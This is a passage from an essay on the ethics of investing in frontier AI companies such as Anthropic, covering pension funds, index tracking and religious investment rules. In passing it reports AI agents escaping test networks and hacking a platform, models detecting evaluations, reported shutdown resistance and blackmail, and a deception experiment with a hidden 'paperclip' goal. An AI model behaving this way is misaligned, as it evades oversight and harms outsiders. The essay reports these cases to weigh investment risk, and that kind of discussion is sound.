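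The beneficiaries also still disagree. *Til hvilken pris*, by the Norwegian humanitarian organisation Norsk Folkehjelp, cites a survey in which 73% of Norwegians would rather the Oil Fund earned a little less if that helped to avoid human rights abuses. This suggests that many people see the fund as more than a resource. But the question was about avoiding abuses, so the survey doesn't show that they would accept lower returns for an exclusion that prevented none.

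Faust's view is most persuasive when the wrong has nothing to do with the institution's own purpose. A university exists to find things out and make them known, so if its own geologists had carried out the survey that the dam company hid, it would have a weak case for treating its shares in the company as only a source of income.

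## Do these reasons apply to frontier AI?

The managers of the dam company clearly did wrong, because they hid a survey from people whose lives depended on it. Frontier AI is a harder case because people who agree about what the companies are doing still disagree about whether it wrongs anyone.

Suppose the bank offers the trustee $10 million of new shares in a frontier AI company, and another client will take them if she declines. The argument for declining has three premises:

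1. Building frontier AI under present conditions wrongs people by exposing them to an unjustified risk of serious harm.
2. Funding or owning a company that does this is a morally significant association with the wrong.
3. Such an association gives an investor a reason to refuse, even if refusing changes nothing.

The second and third premises raise much the same questions for AI as for the dam, so most of the disagreement about AI concerns the first premise. But the trustee's possible reasons don't all depend on that premise in the same way.

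Taint comes from a connection with wrongdoing, so it requires the first premise to be true. If the trustee mistakenly believes it, she may feel ashamed of the shares, but she has no reason to be. If the premise is true, the shares taint even an investor who thinks the danger is nonsense.

Integrity requires only that the investor sincerely believes the premise and has made it one of her commitments. Someone who has spent ten years warning people about AI would betray herself by buying the shares, whether or not her warnings are correct. (On the stricter accounts of integrity, her belief must also be reasonable, or even true.)

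What a purchase expresses depends on what the buyer knows and how she decides, as it did with the dam. If an investor thinks there is a one in ten chance that the company's work will kill everyone, and she buys because the shares look cheap, she shows disregard for other people even if the technology turns out to be harmless.

### Does building frontier AI wrong people?

Drivers expose pedestrians to a risk of death, but few people think careful drivers wrong them. The risk is tiny, most pedestrians benefit from a world with cars, and drivers carry insurance to compensate the people they injure.

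Frontier AI looks very different if its builders are right about the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to 8 million.

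Anthropic repeated the warning to investors in the prospectus for its share sale, writing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledging that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. So unlike an insured driver, the company can't promise that its victims would be compensated, and in the worst case there would be no survivors to compensate.

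The company also has limited means of checking how dangerous its models are. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when they are being tested, which makes the tests less informative. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped their test networks and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Leading labs have since reported several other cases of agents exceeding their limits. These incidents are far less serious than extinction, but they show that the companies can't always contain what they build and that some of the harm already falls on outsiders.

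In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. The journalist Andrew Moran quotes him as writing that an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". This claim supports the first premise more directly than a high estimate of the danger does, because a risk is harder to justify if waiting would make it much smaller. Amodei could answer that his company can't give the world that extra time by stopping alone.

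The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes a fuller case for something close to the first premise in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, although he was explaining why he had taken a job at Anthropic. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, so he objects to the company's lack of authority as well as to the size of the danger.

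Carlsmith then asks what could justify the risk. He concludes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, don't currently justify building it. He thinks the only viable justification is that somebody else might build it anyway. He adds in a footnote that people would probably do better to wait at least a few years even if they cared only about themselves.

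This last claim depends on how likely extinction is, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a two-year delay would mean 120 million more deaths, or 1.5% of the people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% can easily believe that two years of research would lower it by this much, but someone who puts it at 1% can't, because it could fall by one point at most. Counting future generations, as Carlsmith does, strengthens the case for waiting.

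People often reject the first premise because they think the danger is small. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, President Trump called the concerns "a hoax", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called them a distraction. Neither remark gives the trustee much to assess, and Nvidia sells chips to the AI labs. But the estimates of 10% and above are also personal judgements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate the odds.

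Someone could also accept everything Carlsmith says about superintelligence and deny that selling today's models wrongs anyone. That position is harder to defend because today's models help to build the next ones. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. An investor who buys new shares pays for that work to continue.

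#### The careful developer's defence

Anthropic's main defence is that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an experiment from 2023 that shows why the company thinks it needs advanced models of its own. Its researchers were training a version of its model Claude to give helpful answers while it secretly tried to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. They wanted to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Researchers can't test whether a capable model can deceive them without having one.

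This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to advanced models, but it doesn't show that a company has to sell those models or compete to build the best one. Anthropic would presumably answer that sales pay for the computers. But according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*, only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. One week's computing is a crude measure, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rest of the business exists mainly to support safety.

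Whether a careful developer wrongs people depends largely on what would happen without it. Suppose several companies are building dams above a town, and there is a 12% chance that a dam will collapse. A more careful company starts building there too, publishes its surveys and persuades the others to use better concrete. The chance of a collapse falls to 10%, including 2% from its own dam. The townspeople have little reason to complain that this company wronged them by building, since they would have been in more danger without it. They would have a serious complaint if its arrival had made the others build faster and raised the chance to 13%.

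Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably more like the first case, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He is also wary of predictions that the company will do the right thing when doing so would be very costly. He lists sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation among the good things the company might do, and some of these could hurt its sales.

This defence is stronger than saying that somebody else would build the technology anyway. That excuse resembles the one the trustee is trying to resist, that somebody else will buy the shares. A company that defends itself by saying it is careful has to show that people are safer because it exists, and rival companies can't each be more careful than the others. So the first premise is harder to deny for a company that ignores safety than for one that spends heavily on it and supports limits on itself.

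Critics of Anthropic think even the careful company is judged too leniently. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin denies that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is coming whether people like it or not. He thinks that if everyone understood the situation, they would focus on the threat all the AI companies pose to their lives. He asks what difference it would make to be killed by Anthropic's AI instead of OpenAI's, especially if it happened a bit earlier. The obvious answer is that a careful company might make it less likely that any company's AI kills people. But Samin is right that this defence fails if the public could have stopped the race and the careful company's main effect was to speed it up.

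The first premise is plausible but far from established. If Amodei's own estimate of the danger is roughly right, a company needs a very good justification for building these systems. The only one that seems good enough depends on a prediction about how the company's rivals would behave without it.

### A danger that hasn't happened yet

The heir whose ancestor shipped slaves could confirm the wrong from old ledgers, but the worst harm from AI hasn't happened and may never. This doesn't rule out taint, since a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he endangered. If building frontier AI wrongs people in the same way, it is already doing so, and investors are connected to that wrong even if no catastrophe occurs.

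But people know roughly how dangerous drunk driving is. The trustee doesn't know whether the AI company is more like a drunk driver or an ambulance driver. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the company is wronging people, she has some reason to avoid the shares, but a weaker one than she had to avoid the dam company after seeing the hidden survey. The Norwegian test of unacceptable risk suits decisions made under this kind of uncertainty.

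#### A mixed enterprise

Frontier AI companies also do a lot of good. They build tools many people find useful, and Anthropic publishes safety research. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Axios adds that some investors could value the shares less because the directors may put the mission before profit. An investor who buys the shares because she supports that duty expresses something different from one who hopes the directors will ignore it. But a company shows that it takes the duty seriously only when it gives up something valuable to fulfil it.

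The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme for matching employees' donations will together devote roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. If the company is worth $2 trillion, those shares are worth $400 billion, or about $50 for each person alive. Anthropic doesn't offer this money as payment for a risk, and it expects people to benefit far more from the technology itself, though $50 would be an insult as payment for a 10% risk of death.

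Benefits like these can excuse an investor only if she can support them without also supporting the danger. The dam company could publish its survey and go on selling electricity. A frontier AI company can't separate the two as easily, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help people repair them or break in. That makes it harder for the trustee to claim she endorses the good features and opposes the bad ones. The company's revenue also depends on launching new models, as Hindustan Times reports, so its profits come from the activity that critics object to.

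#### When the savers live below the dam

An AI catastrophe would endanger all of the trustee's savers, whereas none of them needed to live below the dam. Alex Friedman, a co-founder of the company Novata, bases a proposal on this kind of shared risk in the Irish Examiner article *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*. He points out that sovereign funds, public pension funds and large endowments own so much of the world economy that a disaster anywhere would hurt them. He wants them to agree on safety standards and fund only companies that meet them.

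Friedman's proposal relies on many large investors acting together, so it gives them a difference-making reason. It doesn't give the trustee a reason to refuse alone, because her savers would be in just as much danger after she refused. But it weakens one argument for buying, because she can't justify the shares just by pointing to her savers' pensions if she also thinks the company has a 10% chance of killing those savers before they retire.

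The savers' exposure to AI can also be a reason to buy. If savers lose their jobs to AI, shares in AI companies might rise and make up for some of their lost wages. A trustee who buys the shares as insurance is taking a danger from AI seriously, so her purchase doesn't express indifference to it. But the insurance is worthless against extinction, and it does nothing for people outside the fund. A saver might accept a risk to her own life in exchange for a better pension, but she can't accept that risk on behalf of someone who owns no shares.

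### When a company admits the danger

The dam company's managers hid the danger, whereas Anthropic described it at length to prospective investors. According to Nolan, Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus to risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its own, Hindustan Times reports. The gap suggests that Anthropic went further than it had to, though page counts don't measure honesty, and shareholders can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus.

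An investor who receives a prospectus warning of human extinction can hardly plead ignorance. If she skips those pages because she cares only about the revenue forecasts, the company's candour makes her indifference more obvious.

The company's admission removes one possible wrong but leaves the main question open. Suppose a second dam company publishes its survey, announces that the dam might drown the town, and keeps filling the reservoir. Unlike the first company, it hasn't deceived anyone, but warning the townspeople isn't the same as getting their consent. A warning also helps people most when they can act on it. The townspeople could move to higher ground, but nobody can move away from a danger to all of humanity.

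Anthropic also admitted only part of the first premise. It told investors that its work is hazardous and that developing more advanced models could increase the risk that they cause harm, but it did not say that the risk is unjustified. Similarly, a surgeon who warns a patient that an operation might kill him isn't admitting that it would be wrong to operate. The cases differ, however, because most of the people whom AI endangers can't refuse the risk as the patient can.

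It would be perverse to refuse shares in the company that warns people and buy shares in an equally dangerous rival that keeps quiet. If investors did this, companies would learn to say less. So the admission seems to count in the company's favour when an investor compares it with its rivals, even though it gives her more to answer for if she buys.

### Investing to make the company safer

Some of the earliest backers of frontier AI companies invested because they feared the technology. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, put money into DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said in 2023 that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". The older chemist makes a similar argument to George, that if George takes the job, a keener man won't get it.

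Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the start. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he called its founding "proliferation" because another competitor might speed up the race. By 2023 he thought his plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had called for a six-month pause in AI research, but the labs he had funded didn't sign its letter. Anthropic said its policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered it by far the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work.

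His argument about displacing careless investors works only if others were ready to fund the company. If they were, he didn't add a competitor to the race, and his investment could help mainly through his influence and what he does with the profits. If they weren't, he helped start a company that might otherwise not have existed, and his investment helped only if that company made people safer.

Tallinn's influence seems to have been limited. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, he said that individual stakeholders had less and less voice as Anthropic grew. He welcomed its decision to delay releasing a powerful model called Mythos, which he considered the first serious sign that a company might restrain itself, but said he had played no direct part in it. His experience suggests that a large early stake isn't enough to steer a company for long, though one case doesn't show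 that such investments never work.

Critics can add that a worried backer gives the company more than money. Engineers who fear AI may take his investment as a sign that the company is safe to work for. He also grows richer as the company grows, which may make him slower to criticise it. But Tallinn has publicly criticised the labs he funded, and he invested out of the same commitment that led him to criticise them. He may have made a mistake, but it is hard to accuse him of lacking integrity or being indifferent to the danger.

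#### The parallel case of work

Carlsmith's new job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he says this wouldn't settle whether he should work there. A person who joins a harmful institution should normally expect to make it more effective at doing harm. But her own work may reduce the harm, and Carlsmith thinks some people he knows are right to do safety work in institutions that are probably harmful overall.

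That leaves the question of whether taking part is wrong even when it has good results. Carlsmith raises it and answers with an intuition about these people, not an argument. The intuition is reasonable, but someone who thinks these people shouldn't work there won't share it.

The comparison also fails on the point most important to the trustee, which is whether an investor can support only part of a company's work. A geologist can join the dam company to monitor the fault line and refuse to do anything else. A shareholder with a thousandth of the company has a thousandth share in everything it does, and can't own or pay for only the safety research. So even if Carlsmith is right to take the job, his defence doesn't cover a passive investor in the same company.

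Carlsmith's own shares raise a problem closer to the trustee's. A reader objected that someone who helps to judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest is real, but accepted the shares for the time being, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own freedom and his family. He said that he might give them up later. He also published his disagreements with Anthropic so that people wouldn't mistake his job for a full endorsement. A trustee who buys shares could publish her doubts too, but she would still have an interest in the company's success.

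She could not easily claim to be a safety-minded backer either. In a company worth $2 trillion, $10 million buys one share in every 200,000, so if Tallinn had little say in what Anthropic did, she will have almost none.

### What each reason amounts to

Taint gives the trustee the least secure reason to refuse, because it depends on the first premise being true of the particular company. The reason is fairly good if the company races ahead without a credible claim to make anyone safer, but doubtful if the company may be reducing the danger. It would be much stronger if there were evidence that managers had hidden an alarming test result or released a model over their safety staff's objections. Moran reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, and a trial might uncover such evidence. The reason would nearly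 disappear if independent research showed that the danger was tiny, or if a public authority with the power to stop the work had examined it carefully and allowed it.

Integrity gives an investor a strong reason to refuse if she already has a serious commitment against building these systems, even while experts disagree about the danger. It gives no such reason to a trustee who has never thought about AI. Nor does it require everyone who fears AI to keep away. An Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026 warned that the labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills humanity within ten years, does safety research at the company. They could both be acting with integrity. For an investor, the verdict depends mostly on her own position: whether she would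 have enough votes to make the company safer, whether her belief would survive a careful look at the evidence, and whose money she is investing.

Expression gives every prospective investor a reason to take the danger seriously, but it gives only some of them a reason to refuse. If the trustee reads the warnings, concludes that the risk is unjustified and buys the shares anyway for the return, she treats other people's lives as none of her business, and she has a strong reason not to do that. If she concludes, after an honest inquiry, that the company makes people safer, she can buy the shares without showing disregard for anyone, and she should be willing to explain why. Her answer could change with new evidence or with a change in what the shares mean to other people. If campaigners gave AI shares the stigma that ties to apartheid South Africa once carried, a buyer would find it harder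 to say that she had only wanted the return.

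## What follows for institutional investors' AI holdings

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so many real trustees now face a choice like the invented trustee's. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, it was the first frontier AI company to list on a stock exchange. Funds could already own parts of other developers through larger companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI. But those funds could say they bought the shares for the search engine or the rockets, and a fund that owns Anthropic can't.

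### From the share sale to the index fund

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81.3 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026) reports that the sum rose to $93.5 billion when the banks running the sale used their option to sell more. Chip and cloud companies paid another $26 billion in a private sale. An investor who put $10 million into newly issued shares got about 120,000 of them, and her money went to the company, less the banks' fee.

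The shares then opened on the exchange at $111.50. Anyone who bought at that price paid another investor rather than Anthropic, and that investor may have bought the same shares for $83 that morning.

The trustee's $10 million would have been about one part in 8,000 of the main sale. The banks had advertised a price of $70 to $78 and still found buyers at $83, so her refusal was very unlikely to leave the company short of money. Any reason to refuse based on making a difference was therefore about as weak as it could be. But investing would have tied her unusually closely to the company, because she would have been paying for its work.

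If her fund also tracks a share index, her refusal might have lasted less than a month. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) reported that Anthropic was due to join the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, on 14 December and the Nasdaq-100 a week later. Nasdaq lets a large newcomer join after 15 trading days. Intropic, a firm that analyses index changes, estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

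NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 would buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic's shares. Those funds hold a little over $800 billion, so Anthropic would make up about 1.5% of their holdings. A saver with $50,000 in one of them would own about $750 of Anthropic, probably without knowing it.

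None of this money reaches Anthropic, but index funds may still help the company indirectly. An investor deciding whether to pay $83 for a new share knows that index funds will have to buy a few weeks later, so she should be more willing to pay. She can't count on a profit, since SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100 (The Standard, *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*, 2026). Still, a fund that turns down the new shares but keeps tracking the index is one of the buyers that other investors are relying on.

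New York City's pension funds track the Russell 3000, a broader index. A spokesperson for the city's comptroller, who supervises the funds, told the news agency AFP that they would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index. That is how index tracking works, but somebody chose to track the index without exceptions, and a large fund can tell its manager to leave a company out. A board that has discussed the company and left its instructions unchanged has a stronger tie to it than the saver with $750, whose tie is weak because they have decided nothing.

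### What pension funds did, and why

The comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Amodei before Anthropic's listing and urged him to postpone it. Daily Sabah reports that the funds Levine oversees hold $330 billion for more than 750,000 people. Only about $7 million of that, 0.002% or about $9 a member, was exposed to Anthropic, so he can hardly have been worried about the existing stake. He wanted the company to deal first with problems of safety, governance and the pace of development, which Anthropic had pointed out itself, according to cash.ch's *Pensionskassen fordern Verschiebung von Anthropic-Börsengang*. Amodei had called for prudence about how fast the technology advances, and Levine argued that the same prudence should apply to the timing of the share sale. Anthropic went ahead with the listing.

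Levine had a difference-making reason to write, since he wanted the company to act differently. He also said that investors had to assess the problems, which is a concern about the savers' money. He asked for a delay, not a boycott. But if the funds then buy the shares through the index, the savers could reasonably ask him what has changed. On Calhoun's account of integrity, he did well to state his judgement publicly, and he would do better still to explain why the funds own the shares despite it.

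AkademikerPension, a Danish fund with about $25 billion, refused to buy shares in a company that develops frontier AI. In May 2026 its chief investment officer, Anders Schelde, told the journalist Frances Schwartzkopff that the fund would not buy SpaceX, either in the share sale or later, and would exclude it from its index portfolio. He thought SpaceX was worth at most $1 trillion, while the company was seeking a valuation of at least $1.8 trillion. He would have refused even at a fair price, because he expected Elon Musk to control about 80% of the votes while serving as chief executive, chief technology officer and chair of the board.

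These objections are about prudence (the investment is bad for savers) and governance (shareholders can't hold the managers to account). An objection of conscience concerns what the company does to other people. Schelde said he would like to invest in SpaceX's technologies if it weren't for the price and Musk's control, so he wasn't refusing because xAI's models might be dangerous. He also expected the fund to own OpenAI through an index once it listed.

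AkademikerPension sometimes acts on conscience, so its reasons for avoiding SpaceX don't reflect a general policy of ignoring ethics. In September 2025 it excluded Israeli state assets because of the war in Gaza and the expansion of settlements, according to ARY News' *Danish pension fund drops Israeli investments over human rights concerns* (2025). Its chief executive described this as a judgement about Israel's ability to uphold human rights.

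An objection to governance can become an objection of conscience when a company is hazardous. If nobody can overrule the person in charge of a dam, that is bad for the shareholders but much worse for the town below it. A fund that refused SpaceX for this reason would be protecting people other than its savers. It would also have to consider whether the same objection applies to Anthropic, because Mint, citing Forbes, reports that the Class A shares sold to the public don't carry voting control.

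Other pension funds bought shares in the offering, including Swedbank's funds in Estonia, which obtained about €6.26 million of them through a Swedish asset manager, according to the Estonian newspaper Äripäev. Their portfolio manager regarded the sale as a special opportunity. This is also a reason of prudence, but in favour of investing. It may have been a good one, although the price soon fell below $83 before recovering. The purchase also gave Estonian savers a closer tie to the company than New York's savers would get through an index, because the Estonians' money helped to fund the offering.

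### Pension money and military AI

Campaigners have raised the question of conscience more directly. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Are pensioners funding the militarisation of AI?* reports that at least 182 public and private pension funds were invested in companies developing AI that the researchers consider high-risk. The researchers picked 32 companies with links to military or security work, including Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces.

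Most of the companies were private, so many of these investments were probably in funding rounds, where the money goes to the company. Investors in private companies also have less information and usually cannot vote at a public shareholders' meeting. That makes it harder for a pension fund to say it is staying invested to improve things.

The figure of 182 measures how widespread the ties are, but not how much money is involved or how closely it is linked to military AI. The researchers counted the funding rounds that each investor had probably joined, because the exact amounts are hard to find. A pension fund that put in $100,000 therefore counts the same as one that put in $100 million. The 32 companies also have very different links to the military. Several have contracts with the US Department of Defense, while Thinking Machines Lab is on the list because one of its advisers joined the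 US Army Reserve.

The moral question also differs from the one about extinction, because someone who objects to AI in warfare can often point to a particular contract or operation. The Centre mentions reports that the US military used Claude in its operation to seize the Venezuelan president in January 2026, though it adds that how the military used it is unclear. Anthropic declined to comment on whether anyone had used Claude for any specific operation. If a company knowingly helps with an unjust military operation, the wrong is actual rather than predicted, so taint has a firmer basis. But many people think that some military uses are right, and an investor who agrees has to judge the operation itself, not just find out that it was military.

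### The Catholic bishops' rule

The US Conference of Catholic Bishops adopted a rule based on conscience the day before Anthropic listed. The bishops approved new investment guidelines by 217 votes to none, with one abstention (Christian, 2026, *U.S. bishops update investment guidelines to address AI, cryptocurrency, private prisons*). Under these guidelines, the conference won't invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person" (quoted in Mint, *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections*).

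The bishops' conference exists partly to teach people about human dignity, so profiting from technology that violates that dignity would go against its purpose. Like the cancer charity that owns tobacco shares, it has a reason of integrity not to invest that an ordinary pension fund may lack. The guidelines are optional for dioceses and other Catholic bodies. The bishops commit to following them when they manage the Church's money, though The Pillar's *How USCCB will weigh ethical investment in the age of AI* explains that this commitment is moral and not legally binding.

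It is much less clear which companies the rule excludes. Suppose a hospital uses a model to write up patients' notes, and an army uses the same model to choose targets without checking them. On a strict reading, one degrading use is enough to exclude the developer, and probably every other company that makes a general-purpose model. On a lenient reading, a developer passes if it makes a reasonable effort to prevent abuse, so the rule might exclude hardly any of them.

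Exposing people to danger may also count as failing to "safeguard" them. Someone who builds a dam without a spillway fails to safeguard the people below it, even if the dam never breaks. If the bishops read their rule this way, they could exclude a company for exposing people to an unjustified risk before any harm occurred, but they would have to judge how big the risk was. Bishop Oscar Cantú, who chairs their task force on AI, admits that bishops don't know much about technology, though he says they are learning quickly.

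FaithInvest, which advises religious investors, recommends more specific rules, such as refusing to own companies that develop AI for autonomous weapons or use it for oppressive surveillance. These rules are easier to apply because an investor can look for the relevant contracts and products. But a list of forbidden uses doesn't address the main worry about frontier AI. A company could refuse all military work and still be building something that its own chief executive thinks might destroy humanity. An investor with that worry needs a rule about how companies develop their models, such as excluding any company that releases a model over its safety staff's objections.

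The bishops also want to press companies to protect children online and support workers who lose their jobs to automation. They have been meeting technology executives and plan to lobby lawmakers, and they don't need to own shares to do either. A well-known institution may therefore give up less influence than it fears when it excludes a company.

Other Catholic investors put more weight on influence. The investment manager CBIS, in *AI and the Catholic Investor's Responsibility*, interprets Pope Leo's call to "disarm" AI as a call to reorient innovation towards people, not abandon it. According to *Catholic funds hold millions in military AI firms* (Pan, 2026), at least six funds marketed as Catholic hold shares in Palantir, which advertises an "AI-powered kill chain". Because the guidelines are voluntary, these funds haven't necessarily broken any rule that applies to them. But a saver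 who chose one of them because it had "Catholic" in its name could reasonably ask how the shares fit with that label.

### Six options for a fund

The table shows how far taint, integrity and expression support six things a fund could do about a frontier AI company. It assumes that the trustees have looked at the evidence and concluded that the company imposes an unjustified risk. If they are wrong, the support from taint disappears.

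| Option | Taint | Integrity | Expression | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline new shares | Strong support | Strong support if the fund has a relevant commitment | Strong support | Any profit on the shares; the refusal is short-lived if the fund tracks an index |
| Exclude the company from index portfolios | Some support | Support if the fund has a relevant commitment | Support, especially once the board has discussed the company | Returns differ from the index; a small fund may have to change manager |
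| Sell shares already held | Support, though the buyer may take on the taint | Support if the fund has a relevant commitment | Support, but a silent sale is not a protest | Trading costs and any later gains |
| Hold the shares and dissent publicly | Weak support, since the tie remains | Support only if the trustees believe that owning the shares is acceptable | Some support | Staff time and a risk of looking hypocritical |
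| Hold the shares and engage with managers | Weak support, unless it is likely to work | Support if the aim is sincere | Weak support if the talks stay private | Staff time; the fund stays invested while the talks continue |
| Let savers opt out | Support for the savers who leave | Strong support for savers with a commitment | Expresses the savers' judgements, not the fund's | Running a second fund |

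#### The cost of leaving one company out

Leaving Anthropic out of a Nasdaq-100 portfolio would have a modest effect on returns. If the shares doubled in a year while the rest of the index didn't change, a fund without them would earn about 1.5 percentage points less than the index. If the shares halved in value, it would earn about 0.75 points more. Trustees who can't predict whether leaving them out will raise or lower returns aren't knowingly giving up their savers' money, as with the Australian National University's fossil fuel shares.

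Administration may be a bigger obstacle. A fund that owns its shares directly can tell its manager to skip one company. A small pension scheme usually buys units in a large index fund alongside other investors and can't change what that fund holds. To exclude a company, it would have to find another fund or pay for a portfolio of its own.

An opt-out has a similar problem of scale. Suppose a second fund that excludes AI developers costs $200,000 a year to run, and each saver who joins has $50,000 in it. If 500 savers join, they each pay 0.8% of their savings a year, which is a lot for a refusal that changes nothing. If 5,000 join, they each pay 0.08%. If the trustees spread the cost over everyone, savers who have no objection to AI would pay too.

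#### Selling to an index fund

Selling the shares raises Cahn's puzzle. A seller can usually reply that a willing buyer takes responsibility for his own purchase. But a fund that sells its Anthropic shares when the company joins an index may well be selling to an index fund, whose savers never decided to buy those shares and so are hardly willing buyers of them. Still, the savers' tie to the company is so weak that the sale seems to do them little moral harm, and their fund would have bought the shares from someone else anyway.

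#### Staying in order to influence the company

The usual argument against selling is that an owner can press the company to improve, but Anthropic's voting structure makes this much harder. The trustee could have used a 15% stake in the dam company to decide a close vote. But if the public's shares don't carry control of Anthropic, all the pension funds, index funds and private investors who own them could vote for the same safety measure and still lose.

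Shareholders can have influence without winning votes. Managers may be embarrassed if most outside investors vote against them, and they may want those investors' goodwill when they next raise money. But Levine's letter is not encouraging, because the company didn't grant his public request even though he was responsible for $330 billion. He was asking for a lot, though, and a smaller request, such as publishing a particular test result, might do better.

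Investors also have to know what to ask for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) describes six roundtables where 62 institutional investors from 12 countries discussed which aims and actions investors could pursue and what support they would need. So even investors who want to engage are apparently still working out how.

Lending may give investors more influence than voting. Anthropic has committed to buying nearly $900 billion of computing power, and Amodei told CNBC that the company would like to borrow at some point. A lender can set conditions before it lends. For example, a group of pension funds could offer to lend only if the company lets outside evaluators publish what they find. This would fail if enough other lenders would lend without the condition. Any fund that lent on these terms would also be financing a company it considers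 dangerous.

A fund with a small holding in Anthropic will struggle to justify keeping it by citing its influence over the company. It has a better case for staying invested if it dissents publicly, since dissent can have value even if it changes nothing.

### Chip makers, cloud providers and the fund's own software

To build its models, Anthropic relies on AI chips from Nvidia and Broadcom and computing power from Amazon and Google. A fund that refuses to invest in Anthropic almost certainly owns shares in all four. Excluding them too would mean giving up a large part of the stock market, but if the fund keeps them, critics can call its refusal of Anthropic arbitrary.

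Widening an exclusion to more AI companies can quickly remove a large share of an index. Before Anthropic joined the Nasdaq-100, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which all develop advanced models, made up about 18% of it, according to weights reported by Mint. Adding Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Broadcom brings the total to about 48%. Assuming the excluded companies earn two percentage points a year more than their replacements, a saver with $50,000 would lose about $15 a year if her fund excluded only Anthropic, $180 if it excluded the three developers, and $480 if it excluded all seven companies. A fund that tracks a broader index would lose less, because these companies make up less of it.

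The Graver Committee's distinction between key components and screws helps a little. Nobody can train a frontier model without advanced chips, so a chip looks more like a key component than a screw. But a key part of a cluster bomb is useful only for cluster bombs, whereas people also use Nvidia's chips for weather forecasts and medical scans. A supplier seems more closely involved in the wrong if it designs its product for the dangerous work, as might be true of some custom AI chips.

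Nvidia, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Micron and TSMC all took part in the private sale of shares in November, which weakens the suppliers' position. They were funding Anthropic's work as well as supplying or competing with it. The shopkeeper who sold the burglar his gloves would become a partner if he also paid for the van in return for a share of the takings. If Anthropic's work wrongs people, these companies are more closely tied to it than an ordinary supplier is.

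The fund's tie to Anthropic, however, is remote. Suppose a chip maker worth $4 trillion owns $4 billion of Anthropic, and the fund owns $50 million of the chip maker. The fund's indirect share of Anthropic is worth $50,000, a thousandth of its investment in the chip maker. It would be odd to treat that investment as the same as buying $50 million of Anthropic.

A fund could exclude companies that decide whether to train more powerful models. This rule would exclude Anthropic but not most chip makers, based on a distinction relevant to the danger. It would also exclude Alphabet, which is much more expensive to avoid. Some funds exclude only companies that get most of their revenue from tobacco. A similar rule for AI would spare Alphabet for a reason unrelated to the risk, since a model is no safer because its developer also sells advertising.

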